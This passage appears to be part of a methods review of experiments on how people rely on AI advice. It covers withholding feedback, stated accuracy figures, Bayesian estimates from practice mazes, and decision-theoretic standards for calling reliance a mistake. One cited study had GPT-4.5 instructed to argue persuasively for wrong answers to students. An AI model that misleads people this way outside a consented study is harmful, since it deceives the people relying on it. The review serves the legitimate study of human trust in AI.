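The AI's six errors fell at random among the thirty mazes. About 30% of participants would encounter no errors in their first five mazes, and about 25% would encounter two or more. Feedback would therefore make the same AI look perfect to some people at the start of the test and poor to others.

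Feedback would also make the errors hard to compare. The overreliance score uses only the AI's wrong answers, and feedback would show participants that each one was wrong. Someone who accepted the first wrong exit and then found out might check the next five much more carefully. Their score would then reflect both how much they relied on the AI at the start and how quickly they learned from the feedback.

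Random assignment spreads lucky and unlucky orders about evenly across the groups, so feedback would mainly add noise to the comparison between interfaces. It could bias the comparison if people with one interface reacted more strongly to errors than people with the other.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The main evidence for withholding feedback comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). They suggest that most drivers would forgive themselves for choosing a bad route but hesitate to use a satnav again after it made the same mistake. They tested this idea in five studies with almost 2,400 people.

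In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They forecast how well real past students had done compared with their classmates, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants began with 15 practice forecasts and saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result each time. Others saw only the model's results or only their own, and a fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more students.

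People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. With ordinary feedback, people learn about the algorithm and themselves at the same time. Dietvorst and colleagues could separate the two effects because they showed some participants only their own results.

The maze experiments differed from the admissions study in two ways that may matter. Maze participants could accept or reject each suggestion, while participants in the admissions study made a single choice that covered all ten forecasts. The maze AI was also exactly right 80% of the time, whereas a forecast of a student's exact rank is nearly always wrong by some amount, so people who watched the admissions model saw it err repeatedly.

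Ahn and colleagues found that feedback had the opposite effect on average. Among their 1,511 participants, those who learned each couple's decision after forecasting it gave the AI's advice more weight, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments.

However, the average combines stronger reactions for and against the advice. Feedback raised the share of cases in which people moved past the AI's forecast, from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share in which they moved away from it, from 3.2% to 6.6%.

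Some of the increase in average weight of advice may not reflect greater trust. A participant who goes from 40% to 90% after the AI says 80% has a weight of advice of 1.25, so forecasts more extreme than the AI's raise the average. Feedback may have encouraged such forecasts, because the true outcome was always yes or no.

Ahn and colleagues also found that people relied less on the AI for the next couple after moving towards a forecast that turned out worse than their own first guess. This happened only among people who received feedback. The analysis was exploratory, but it is direct evidence that the order of an AI's errors can affect reliance.

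In both projects the algorithm was better than people on average, but seeing its results made people rely on it less in one and more in the other. A researcher who gives feedback therefore can't safely predict whether it will raise or lower reliance, or correct for the effect afterwards.

It is less clear whether feedback would distort a comparison between explanations. Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback changed the effect of their explanations on reliance, but their intervals allow for changes of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, about as large as the effect of feedback itself.

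### Good and bad advisers, with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to reliance when feedback is missing. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and said how sure they were. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half right, no better than guessing.

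Each student then discussed by text five of the questions with an "advisor" and answered them again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

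In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. In Experiment 2, 128 students went through the same procedure without this feedback. Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third with 420 students and assigned feedback at random. For some students, they also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint such as "The correct answer is: A".

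Experiment 3 also changed the final question. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure of. In the third, it was about the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was a case of overreliance. The table shows how many students switched in the final round.

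| Experiment and type of advice | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

Students relied much more on an adviser with a good record than on one with a bad record when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

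In Experiment 1, students' reliance on the adviser changed over the first four conversations. When a good adviser disagreed with them, they switched to the adviser's answer 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. With a bad adviser, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. In Experiment 2, reliance did not change systematically in any group over the first four conversations.

Reliance was almost as steady in Experiment 3. It changed detectably in only one of the four groups without feedback, the students who talked to a good adviser. Their reliance rose from 65% to 100% over four conversations, then dropped to 38% on the harder final question. The 100% comes from only 18 conversations, so it may not mean much.

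### Steady reliance is not neutral reliance

These results support the main purpose of the precaution. When researchers withhold feedback, people's reliance on an AI mostly stays at its initial level, although that level may be far from neutral.

In Experiment 2, students without feedback switched about 89% of the time, whatever the adviser's record. In Experiment 1, students who had watched their adviser get everything right switched 95% of the time. Without feedback, therefore, an adviser that was always wrong had nearly as much influence as one that people knew to be reliable. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models tends to start high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes.

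Experiment 3 complicates this a little. Without feedback, people relied on the conversational adviser less than people who got feedback on a good adviser, and more than people who got feedback on a bad one. Feedback therefore seems to have raised reliance on the good adviser as well as lowering it for the bad one. People relied much less on the one-line hints, which are the closest match to a maze AI that simply names an exit. The starting level of reliance clearly depends on the type of advice and on how sure people are of their own answers. Researchers who withhold feedback need to measure that level, because they can't assume it is moderate.

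Maze participants did have a better basis for their starting level than these students, because they had already practised with feedback.

Trust can also change while reliance stays steady, so reliance figures alone can miss the change. After Experiment 2, students rated how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the good adviser 3.0 and the bad one 4.0, although they had followed both equally often. Some students had apparently noticed that something was wrong but had not acted on it.

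In Experiment 4, everyone received feedback, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People switched to GPT-5's final answer 90% of the time if GPT-5 had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A mixed record therefore hurt the AI more than human advisers, which fits the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues that people judge algorithms more harshly than humans for their mistakes. But human advisers sometimes defended right answers with invented facts, so even a perfect record may have earned them little credit.

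### How people judge an adviser without feedback

People who never see the right answer can still compare an adviser's answers with their own. If someone is 90% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. If they are only guessing, they learn very little from the disagreement. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people learn whom to trust by giving more weight to agreement and disagreement when they feel confident.

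Their first experiment had 46 volunteers, who each received about 400 pieces of advice on which of two boxes held more dots. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the volunteers heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The more accurate advisers had more influence on volunteers with or without the tone, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups.

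In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated accuracy from agreement. One adviser, for example, was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the volunteer 80% of the time, because it tended to repeat the volunteer's mistakes. Volunteers without feedback said they trusted advisers who often agreed with them, even inaccurate ones. Accuracy had some effect on their stated trust, but less than agreement did. Even volunteers who received feedback preferred advisers who agreed with them.

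The third experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with the volunteers equally often, but differed in when they agreed. One agreed more often when a volunteer was right and confident, and less often when the volunteer was right but unsure. Volunteers tended to trust this adviser most when they got no feedback and least when they got feedback. The low trust with feedback may be because the adviser supported them mainly when they didn't need it.

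Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge AI advice in a similar way. They asked 301 people to predict the outcomes of 30 speed dates with a model's help but without feedback. In the first 20 cases, earlier participants had felt confident and had mostly given the same answer. The model had three versions, each of which was right in 14 of these cases. But one version gave the popular answer in all 20, one in 14 and one in 8.

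For the last ten cases, which people found harder, all three versions of the model gave identical advice. People who had used the most agreeable version switched to its answers more often than people who had used the least agreeable one. They also followed it more when it was wrong, and thought it more accurate and competent. In another experiment, researchers told 466 people the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. People's reliance on the model then depended mostly on that figure, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer made much difference.

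This is compatible with the flat reliance that Jones and colleagues observed, because their design removed the cue that people normally use. Every adviser agreed with the student in two of the first four conversations, and two of the four answers that the student had felt confident about were wrong. A student therefore got as much agreement from an adviser that was always right as from one that was always wrong. Students also had only five conversations, compared with hundreds of pieces of advice in the dots experiments.

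In many tasks, such as small mazes, people's confident answers are mostly right. Participants can therefore learn about the AI from whether it agrees with those answers, so their reliance on it could drift during a test even if nobody tells them anything.

### Why the same AI can look less reliable on harder tasks

How often an AI agrees with someone depends on that person's accuracy as well as the AI's. With four exits instead of two options, they can both be wrong and still disagree. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability b, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong exits, the probability of agreement is:

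ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / 3

People in the maze pilots were right 83.5% of the time on average. They would agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time on about 68% of mazes (0.8 × 0.835 + 0.2 × 0.165 / 3). Someone who is right half the time would agree with the same AI on about 43% (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 / 3). The table gives the agreement rate for other combinations of human and AI accuracy.

| Person's accuracy alone | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI always right |
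|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 58% | 76% | 95% |
| 83.5% | 52% | 68% | 84% |
| 50% | 37% | 43% | 50% |
| 25% (guessing) | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If people blamed the AI for every disagreement, the weaker solver would think an AI with 80% accuracy was wrong more often than right, while the stronger solver would think better of an AI with 60% accuracy. Weak solvers would also find it harder to tell a good AI from a bad one. Raising the AI's accuracy from 60% to 100% increases agreement by 31 percentage points for the stronger solver, 13 for the weaker one, and zero for someone who guesses.

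Making a task harder can therefore make the same AI look less reliable. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because people who know they are struggling may blame themselves for a disagreement. The person's errors and the AI's may also not be independent, since a maze with a tempting wrong turn might mislead both the person and a real AI. Maze participants also saw the suggestion from the start, so those who didn't try to solve the maze had no answer of their own to compare with it.

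In the first maze study, people overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. If the larger mazes had made the AI seem less reliable, people should have relied on it less. Changes in its apparent reliability therefore can't explain this result, though they could have reduced the difference.

### Explanations as hidden feedback

People can also learn from an explanation whether the AI was right. A highlighted path that crosses a wall shows that the suggestion is wrong, and one that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that it is right.

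In the maze experiments, the researchers withheld feedback from everyone, but one group could recover much of it from the explanations. This is an inference from the design, because Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report what participants learned about the AI during the test. The estimates for hard mazes suggest that the difference could be considerable. A typical participant rejected about two of the three wrong suggestions with highlighting and about one without it, although people can reject a wrong suggestion without realising that it is wrong.

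The extra information could make explanations look more effective at helping people check the AI than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that highlighting makes checking easier and that this alone reduces overreliance from 60% to 30%. Suppose also that people notice 70% of the AI's errors with highlighting and 40% without it, and that each error they notice makes them 5 percentage points less likely to accept a later wrong answer.

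In a test with six AI errors, each error comes after an average of 2.5 others. People with highlighting will have noticed 1.75 of these, and people without it only 1. Average overreliance falls to about 21% with highlighting and 55% without it, so the gap between the groups grows from 30 to 34 points. If everyone received feedback, both groups would know about all 2.5 earlier errors, and the gap would return to 30 points. In this case, giving feedback would isolate the effect of easier checking better than withholding it.

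People may not react to errors this way. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback often resisted false claims in the first four conversations. The adviser persuaded them 48% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer and 81% of the time when it argued for a right one. Yet students who had heard only false claims relied on it just as much in the final conversation, so doubting its arguments had not made them distrust the adviser.

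A line through a wall is stronger evidence that the AI is wrong than a doubtful argument is, so it might do more to change people's opinion of the AI. But people who spot the wall before answering don't end up with a worse answer, whereas the drop in reliance that Ahn and colleagues observed came after people had followed the AI and done worse. Highlighting also reveals the AI's successes, which outnumbered its errors by four to one in the mazes, so it could just as well increase trust.

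Researchers could look for this kind of learning by comparing how the groups respond to the AI's first and last errors in the test. The gap between the groups should stay about the same if highlighting works only by making mazes easier to check, but it should change if people are also learning about the AI. Researchers could also tell participants that a different AI produced each suggestion, which would give them less reason to distrust a suggestion because of an earlier error.

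A designer who needs to know the total effect has less reason to worry about this kind of feedback, because users of the finished product would also learn from the explanations.

### Feedback during practice or at the end

Researchers can also give feedback during practice and withhold it during the test, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) did the same on a larger scale in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. In their main experiment, 596 people judged 50 cases with advice from a machine. Depending on their group, they had to say whether a defendant would reoffend, whether someone wanted a second date, or whether a person in a photograph was over 21.

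After each of the first 25 cases, participants learned whether they and the machine had been right. The researchers withheld this feedback for the other 25 so that participants would not revise the picture of the machine's errors they had formed during practice. In their admissions study, Dietvorst and colleagues similarly gave feedback on the 15 practice forecasts but not on the ten that counted towards the bonus.

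Practice with feedback gives everyone some experience of the AI, but it may teach them what kinds of errors the AI makes as well as how often it is right. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared equally accurate machines, some of which were wrong on cases that most people also got wrong, and others on cases that most people found easy. When the machine disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 43% of the time if its errors were human-like and 26% of the time if it failed on easy cases.

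The maze practice may have created a difference of this kind. The AI was right 80% of the time in both groups, but people in the easy and medium group saw it fail on an easy maze, while people in the hard group saw it fail only on a hard one. Vasconcelos and colleagues had kept only easy mazes that all six pilot workers solved. Failing on a hard maze is more forgivable, so the AI may have seemed less competent to the easy and medium group.

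The number of errors during practice also matters, and Vasconcelos and colleagues fixed it for each group. If each answer had instead had an 80% chance of being right, about 38% of people would have seen at most one error in ten practice mazes, and about 12% would have seen four or more.

Researchers also have to decide what the feedback reveals. With two options, people who learn whether their own answer was right can work out whether the AI was right too. With four, someone who rejects the exit the AI suggested and learns that their own choice was wrong still doesn't know whether the AI was right, unless they also see the true exit. People who often reject the AI would then learn less about its accuracy than people who follow it.

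Reliance may still change when practice ends, so reliance during practice may not be a good guide to reliance in the test. In the experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people were about 7 percentage points more likely to switch to the machine's answer in the phase without feedback. The lack of feedback may not be the reason, because that phase also came later, participants were paid for right answers in it, and they had just learned how accurate the machine had been overall.

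Researchers can also reveal the right answers after the last case, when the answers can no longer affect anyone's decisions. Jones and colleagues gave every participant a full list of questions and answers at the end, and explained that they had instructed the adviser to argue for particular positions. This is especially important when a study may have left people with false beliefs. Researchers who want to measure trust have to ask about it before revealing the answers, or the answers will influence how people rate the AI.

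Some researchers give a summary after each block of cases. Pescetelli and Yeung told all volunteers, including those who received no feedback on individual answers, how often their final answers had been right. Each adviser appeared equally often in every block, so the summary could not favour any of them. But in a study with a single AI, people who learn from such a summary that they are doing badly alone may start to rely on the AI more.

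The best choice also depends on the situation the experiment represents. As Lu and Yin point out, a college that rejects an applicant never finds out how that person would have done there. People who ask a chatbot for career or financial advice may wait years for the result, and many other things could have caused it. A test without feedback is realistic for decisions like these, but less so for a satnav, whose users find out within minutes whether they are stuck in traffic.

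## Withholding the system's accuracy

Maze participants could learn from practice how often the AI was right, but Vasconcelos and colleagues never told them its accuracy rate, because a stated figure can raise or lower trust. Other experiments show that this worry was reasonable, but also that people who get no figure make their own assumptions, which may be far from neutral. Without a figure, it is also harder to say whether someone who accepted a wrong answer made a mistake.

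### How a stated figure changes reliance

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some participants read that the model had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of daters, while others got no figure. Everyone saw the same dates and predictions. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies that made the same predictions for all 40 dates.

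Over the first 20 dates, people who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who read that it was 60% or 70% accurate. People given no figure behaved much like the 60% and 70% groups. But the stated accuracy accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. People who read the same figure still differed widely, so stating the AI's accuracy in the maze experiments would probably not have kept everyone's trust at the same level.

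Some participants also earned ten cents for each correct prediction, which made no detectable difference to how often they followed the model. In the maze tasks, however, a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Maze solvers could check the AI by working harder, but participants could not work out how a speed date went, however hard they tried.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. With a model's prediction beside each review, they were right 62% of the time, and when the screen also showed the model's accuracy of 87%, they were right 75% of the time. Showing the accuracy helped because it made people rely more on a model that was much better than they were, though they would have done even better by following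 it every time.

Other participants saw the same predictions with a false accuracy figure of 70%, 60% or 50%. They followed the model slightly less as the figure fell. But even those shown 50% followed it more than those shown no figure, although 50% is no better than chance on a two-way question. This effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times". Perhaps any percentage makes a system sound well tested, and people think harder about what the number means when it is given as a count.

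The two experiments gave different results on what people assume when they aren't told a system's accuracy. In the speed-dating task, participants who weren't told the accuracy behaved like those who were told it was 60% or 70%. In the review task, they relied on the model less than participants who were told it was right half the time. Researchers who withhold the accuracy therefore can't tell what accuracy their participants assume.

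### After people have seen the AI at work

Halfway through the speed-dating experiment, all participants learned how many of the first 20 dates they and the model had each predicted correctly. The model had scored 80%. The accuracy stated at the start still affected how often people switched, but it now accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation.

People also agreed with the model more often after seeing its score, even if they had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it scored 80%. They may have compared its score with their own rather than with the stated 95%. Only 3.4% of participants had done as well as the model, so 80% probably looked impressive.

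Yin and colleagues then varied the score that people saw the model get. In an experiment with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. It still affected reliance after people saw the model score 100%, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55%. A further experiment with 1,042 people used a wider gap, with stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and the stated accuracy then affected reliance even after a score of 55%. The observed score affected reliance whatever the stated accuracy had been.

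Telling participants the AI's accuracy would probably have had less effect in the maze experiments than in a study without practice, because they had already seen the AI at work. But they had seen only five or ten of its answers and had to count for themselves how many were correct. Yin and colleagues warn that a few early cases can mislead people into distrusting an accurate model.

### Overall accuracy and confidence in each answer

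An overall accuracy figure is an average, so an AI that is right 80% of the time might be right 95% of the time on half of its cases and 65% of the time on the other half. Many systems can also give a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. People can use overall accuracy to decide how much to rely on the AI in general, and confidence scores to decide when to rely on it.

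Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, point out that the accuracy figure in the hotel-review experiment made people accept more of the model's wrong predictions as well as more of its right ones. They tested confidence scores with 72 people, who used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After practice, everyone learned the model's accuracy on the last ten practice cases. Half also saw a confidence score for each case, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people.

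Without confidence scores, people switched to the model's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. When they saw the scores, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. This happened even in a version where people had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer.

However, the scores did not make final decisions more accurate. The model was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When a low score led people to keep their own answer, that answer was no better than the model's. Each version of the experiment had only nine participants, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement.

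*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), a speed-dating experiment with 1,224 people, gave participants both confidence scores and a stated accuracy, and found that confidence scores had less effect. When the model got 55% of the first 20 dates right, high confidence scores made participants think each prediction was about 7 percentage points more likely to be correct, but had no reliable effect on how often they followed it. A stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% increased switching to the model's prediction by 5.5 percentage points.

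The design may explain the difference from the income study. Each person saw scores from only one range, either 50% to 80% or 80% to 100%, so the scores were less useful for telling strong predictions from weak ones.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested several additions to an AI that helped people plan meals for diabetes. The 18 people who saw confidence levels made more accurate decisions, and their average rating of the AI's accuracy rose from 5.0 to 5.7. Their trust rating changed little, from 5.2 to 5.0. People answered every question three times, first alone, then with the AI, then with the addition. No group gave a third answer without an addition, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the question again.

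In the maze experiments, a useful confidence score would have been a kind of explanation, because it would have shown which answers were most likely to be wrong. An overall accuracy figure of 80% would not have shown this, because it would have been the same for every maze.

### What people assume without a figure

People can rate a system as accurate even when its output is random. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018), 12 people wrote about recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the "E-meter" appeared to show how positive or negative their writing was, but it moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction. The median rating of its accuracy was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate".

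Several people had tested the gauge by typing cheerful or gloomy words and were still satisfied with it. Others made excuses for it, and one wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". The study was tiny and had no comparison group, and Springer and colleagues changed the design between the first four participants. A mood gauge is also easier to misjudge than a maze solver, because nobody can check a mood against a right answer. But the study shows that people can assume a system works when they don't know whether it does.

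People can also perform better because they believe an AI is helping them, which is a placebo effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft et al., 2024), people performed better and responded faster when they thought a fake AI was assisting them, even if the researchers had told them to expect it to do badly. A comparison between people with and without an AI could therefore include a placebo effect. This is not a problem for the main maze comparisons, in which everyone had the AI.

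Descriptions of a system can still affect people's opinions of it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same mental health chatbot but told some people that it was caring, some that it was manipulative, and some that it had no motives. Those who came to see it as caring also rated it as more trustworthy and more effective. This link may partly reflect participants' existing attitudes, since someone who already liked chatbots might have been more willing to believe that this one cared.

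### What the practice mazes could teach

Maze participants weren't told the system's accuracy, so they had to estimate it by combining their existing beliefs about AI with what they saw during practice. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much they could learn from the practice.

Suppose a participant begins with no idea of the AI's accuracy and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. After the AI gets s mazes right and f wrong, the participant's belief follows a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its mean is the participant's best estimate of the AI's accuracy:

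estimate = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

People in the easy and medium group saw the AI get eight mazes right out of ten. Their belief about its accuracy would be Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 75% and a 95% credible interval of 48% to 94%. People in the hard group saw it get four right out of five. Their belief would be Beta(5, 2), with a mean of 71% and a wider interval of 36% to 96%. The hard group should think it 23% likely that the AI is right less than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the other group.

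The hard group therefore had less evidence about the AI, although they had more reason to need its help. But the other group may not have had much more evidence. If their ten practice mazes were five easy and five medium, and they judged the AI separately on each kind, they also had only five examples of each.

Few people are likely to start with no opinion. The table also includes a sceptic who expects the AI to be right 50% of the time and an enthusiast who expects it to be right 90% of the time. Both hold their opinion as firmly as if they had already watched the AI solve ten mazes.

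| Participant | Estimate before practice | After 8 right out of 10 | After 4 right out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| Sceptic, Beta(5, 5) | 50% | 65% | 60% |
| Enthusiast, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 85% | 87% |

The sceptic's and the enthusiast's estimates begin 40 percentage points apart. Ten practice mazes reduce the gap to 20 points, but five reduce it only to 27. People in the hard group, who had the shorter practice, would therefore have kept more of their earlier opinions about AI. After five mazes, the sceptic's estimate is lower than it would be after ten and the enthusiast's is higher, so nobody can say whether the shorter practice made the hard group more or less trusting on average.

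These differences affect comparisons between hard mazes and smaller ones, but not comparisons between groups solving mazes of the same size. Participants would learn the AI's accuracy slowly through practice, because they would need to see it solve around 100 mazes to know its accuracy to within about eight percentage points.

### When accepting a wrong answer is a mistake

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if they gave participants enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. By the same reasoning, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

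The table lists the parts of a decision problem as they define it. In their example, someone uses an AI to decide whether to book a flight that may be late. The last column applies the definition to the mazes.

| Part | Flight | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| State: the unknown fact | Whether the flight will be late | Which exit is the true one |
| Signal: what the person sees | Flight details and the AI's prediction | The maze, the AI's suggestion and sometimes a path |
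| Prior: how likely each state is before the signal | How often flights are late | How often each exit is the true one |
| Actions: the available choices | Book or don't book | Pick one of four exits |
| Scoring rule: the reward for each action in each state | Gains and losses in dollars | In most studies, the same pay for any answer |

People also need to know how signals relate to states, which includes how often the AI is right. A rational person uses this to turn the prior into q(θ), the probability of each state θ given the signal. They then choose the action a with the highest expected score:

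expected score of a = Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

Here S(a, θ) is the score for action a in state θ, and the sum runs over all possible states.

In one version of the flight problem, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average (0.6 × 0.50 − 0.4 × 1.00), while not booking gains 2 cents (−0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80). The best choice is not to book, even though the flight will probably be on time. Participants who didn't know the chance of a delay or the penalties couldn't have worked this out.

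Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to find the best choice, 7 in every version of the experiment and 3 in some versions. The hotel-review study partly met this standard, and the speed-dating study by Yin and colleagues did not. Hullman and colleagues also criticise studies for giving participants contradictory information by stating one accuracy and then letting them experience another.

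They accept that a randomised study can show that an interface changed people's behaviour, even if participants lacked this information. The finding that highlighted paths reduced how often people accepted wrong answers therefore stands. They object to the further claim that people who accepted those answers decided badly.

The mazes are unusual because each picture contains the whole answer, so a perfect solver could find the true exit without knowing anything about the AI. Real people have to trace paths through a 50 × 50 grid, and whether that is worth the effort depends partly on how likely the AI is to be wrong and on the reward. Most maze studies paid a flat amount, so a participant in those studies who cared only about money and time should have accepted every suggestion at once.

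Even a participant who tries hard can have good reason to accept a wrong answer. Suppose someone in the hard group traces a maze without highlighting, gets lost a few times, and settles on exit B. They think they are right about half the time on mazes like this. The AI suggests exit C, and after practice they estimate its accuracy at 71%. If its errors and theirs are independent and spread evenly over the wrong exits, the relative likelihoods are:

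- C is right: 0.71 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.119
- B is right: 0.5 × 0.29 / 3 = 0.048
- One of the other two exits is right: 2 × (0.29 / 3) × (0.5 / 3) = 0.032

Dividing each by their total gives a 60% chance that C is right and a 24% chance that B is, so the participant should choose C. If the true exit is B, the researchers will count that choice as overreliance, although it was the best one given what the participant knew. If the researchers had told the participant that the system was 80% accurate, the chance for C would have risen to 71%, making it look even more reasonable to accept the wrong answer.

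Under these assumptions, the best policy in a disagreement is to choose the answer more likely to be right. Someone who solves such mazes correctly 90% of the time should keep their own answer rather than accept exit C.

A false accuracy figure can make poor decisions look reasonable. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted, with advice from an AI, whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training cases that matched this figure. In the test, the AI was right only 58% of the time because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. The researchers called people's tendency to follow the wrong predictions anchoring bias, which means sticking too closely to the first answer one sees.

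Collins argues that people made reasonable use of what the researchers had told them. If a participant who is right 60% of the time alone disagrees with an AI that is right 85% of the time, the AI has a 79% chance of being right, assuming independent errors. The participant should then follow the AI. At the AI's real accuracy of 58%, the chance falls to 48%, so the participant would be slightly better off keeping their own answer, but participants had no way of knowing the real accuracy. The maze experiments avoided this problem because the AI was right 80% of the time in both practice and the test.

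### How much people rely on the AI, and when

People can follow an AI about as often as they should but choose the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues separate these two problems. They compare a person's reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, with the level that would earn a rational person the most. They then split the person's lost score into two parts:

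reliance loss = best possible score − best score at the person's own reliance level

discrimination loss = best score at the person's own reliance level − the person's actual score

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To compare different experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most a rational person could gain by deciding case by case whether to follow the AI, compared with always or never following it.

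For example, suppose a person disagrees with the AI on ten questions that each have two possible answers. The AI has a 90% chance of being right on six of them and a 30% chance on the other four. The best policy is to follow the AI on the first six and ignore it on the rest. The table shows the losses before the division.

| Policy | Reliance level | Expected right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
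|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI in the six strong cases | 60% | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow it in the six strong cases and two weak ones | 80% | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Always follow it | 100% | 6.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Follow it in six cases chosen at random | 60% | 5.3 | 0 | 2.9 |

The person who chooses at random has exactly the right reliance level but does worse than someone who always follows the AI. The person with an 80% reliance level might follow the AI a little less if they knew its true overall accuracy. Knowing this would not help the random chooser, who needs to know which of the AI's answers are weak.

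Real people may use an overall accuracy figure in less obvious ways. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel-review data, they found that people who saw the model's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw highlights of the words most important to the model, but a smaller discrimination loss. The smaller discrimination loss is a little surprising because the accuracy figure was the same for every review. Perhaps people who knew that the model was good overruled it only when they had a strong reason.

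Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve people's decisions because the explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it somewhat too much, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

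## Measuring or varying trust instead of suppressing it

An explanation may change how much people trust an AI, even when researchers present the AI plainly. Researchers can find out only by measuring trust with and without the explanation, which is a manipulation check. Vasconcelos and colleagues collected trust ratings that would have allowed this check but never reported them.

Such a check can show that trust was about the same in both groups, but not that the plain name or the missing accuracy figure kept it the same. Showing that would require more groups who saw a different name or were given an accuracy figure.

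### Trust questionnaires

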